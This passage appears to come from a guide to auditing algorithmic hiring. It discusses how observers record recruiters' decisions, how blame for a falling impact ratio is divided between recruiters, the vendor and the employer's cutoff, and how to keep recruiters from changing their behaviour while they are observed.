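- which candidates skipped the tool;
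- whether recruiters opened the files of people they rejected.

Two observers could separately record the same 50 decisions and report how often they agreed. Their explanations would still depend on judgement, but a regulator could compare the facts they recorded.

### Who gets the blame?

A company that hires observers may blame its recruiters for a problem with its software. In the invented case, the six rescues are the most vivid detail, and a manager might ban rescues in response. That would raise the impact ratio only from 0.52 to 0.60. Most of the fall from 0.90 happened when the cutoff rose to 85, and the recruiters may not have chosen that cutoff.

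The team should therefore report the ratio with and without each step, as in the table above, and name who controls that step. The company could, for example, pass everyone who scores at least 70 and choose among them by another method. If it drew lots, the expected ratio would be 0.90. The company should also find out whether people who score 85 do the job better than people who score 70, because if they don't, the higher cutoff widens the gap for no benefit.

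The vendor can also be blamed unfairly, as might have happened at the Swedish retailer if nobody had separated the algorithm's list from the managers' choices. But recruiters have more to lose from being watched. Before the fieldwork starts, the employer should agree in writing not to use the notes to discipline anyone except for serious misconduct, and recruiters should know about that exception in advance. Otherwise, recruiters will probably stop rescuing candidates who fall below the cutoff while the observer is there, and she will report that nobody makes exceptions to it.
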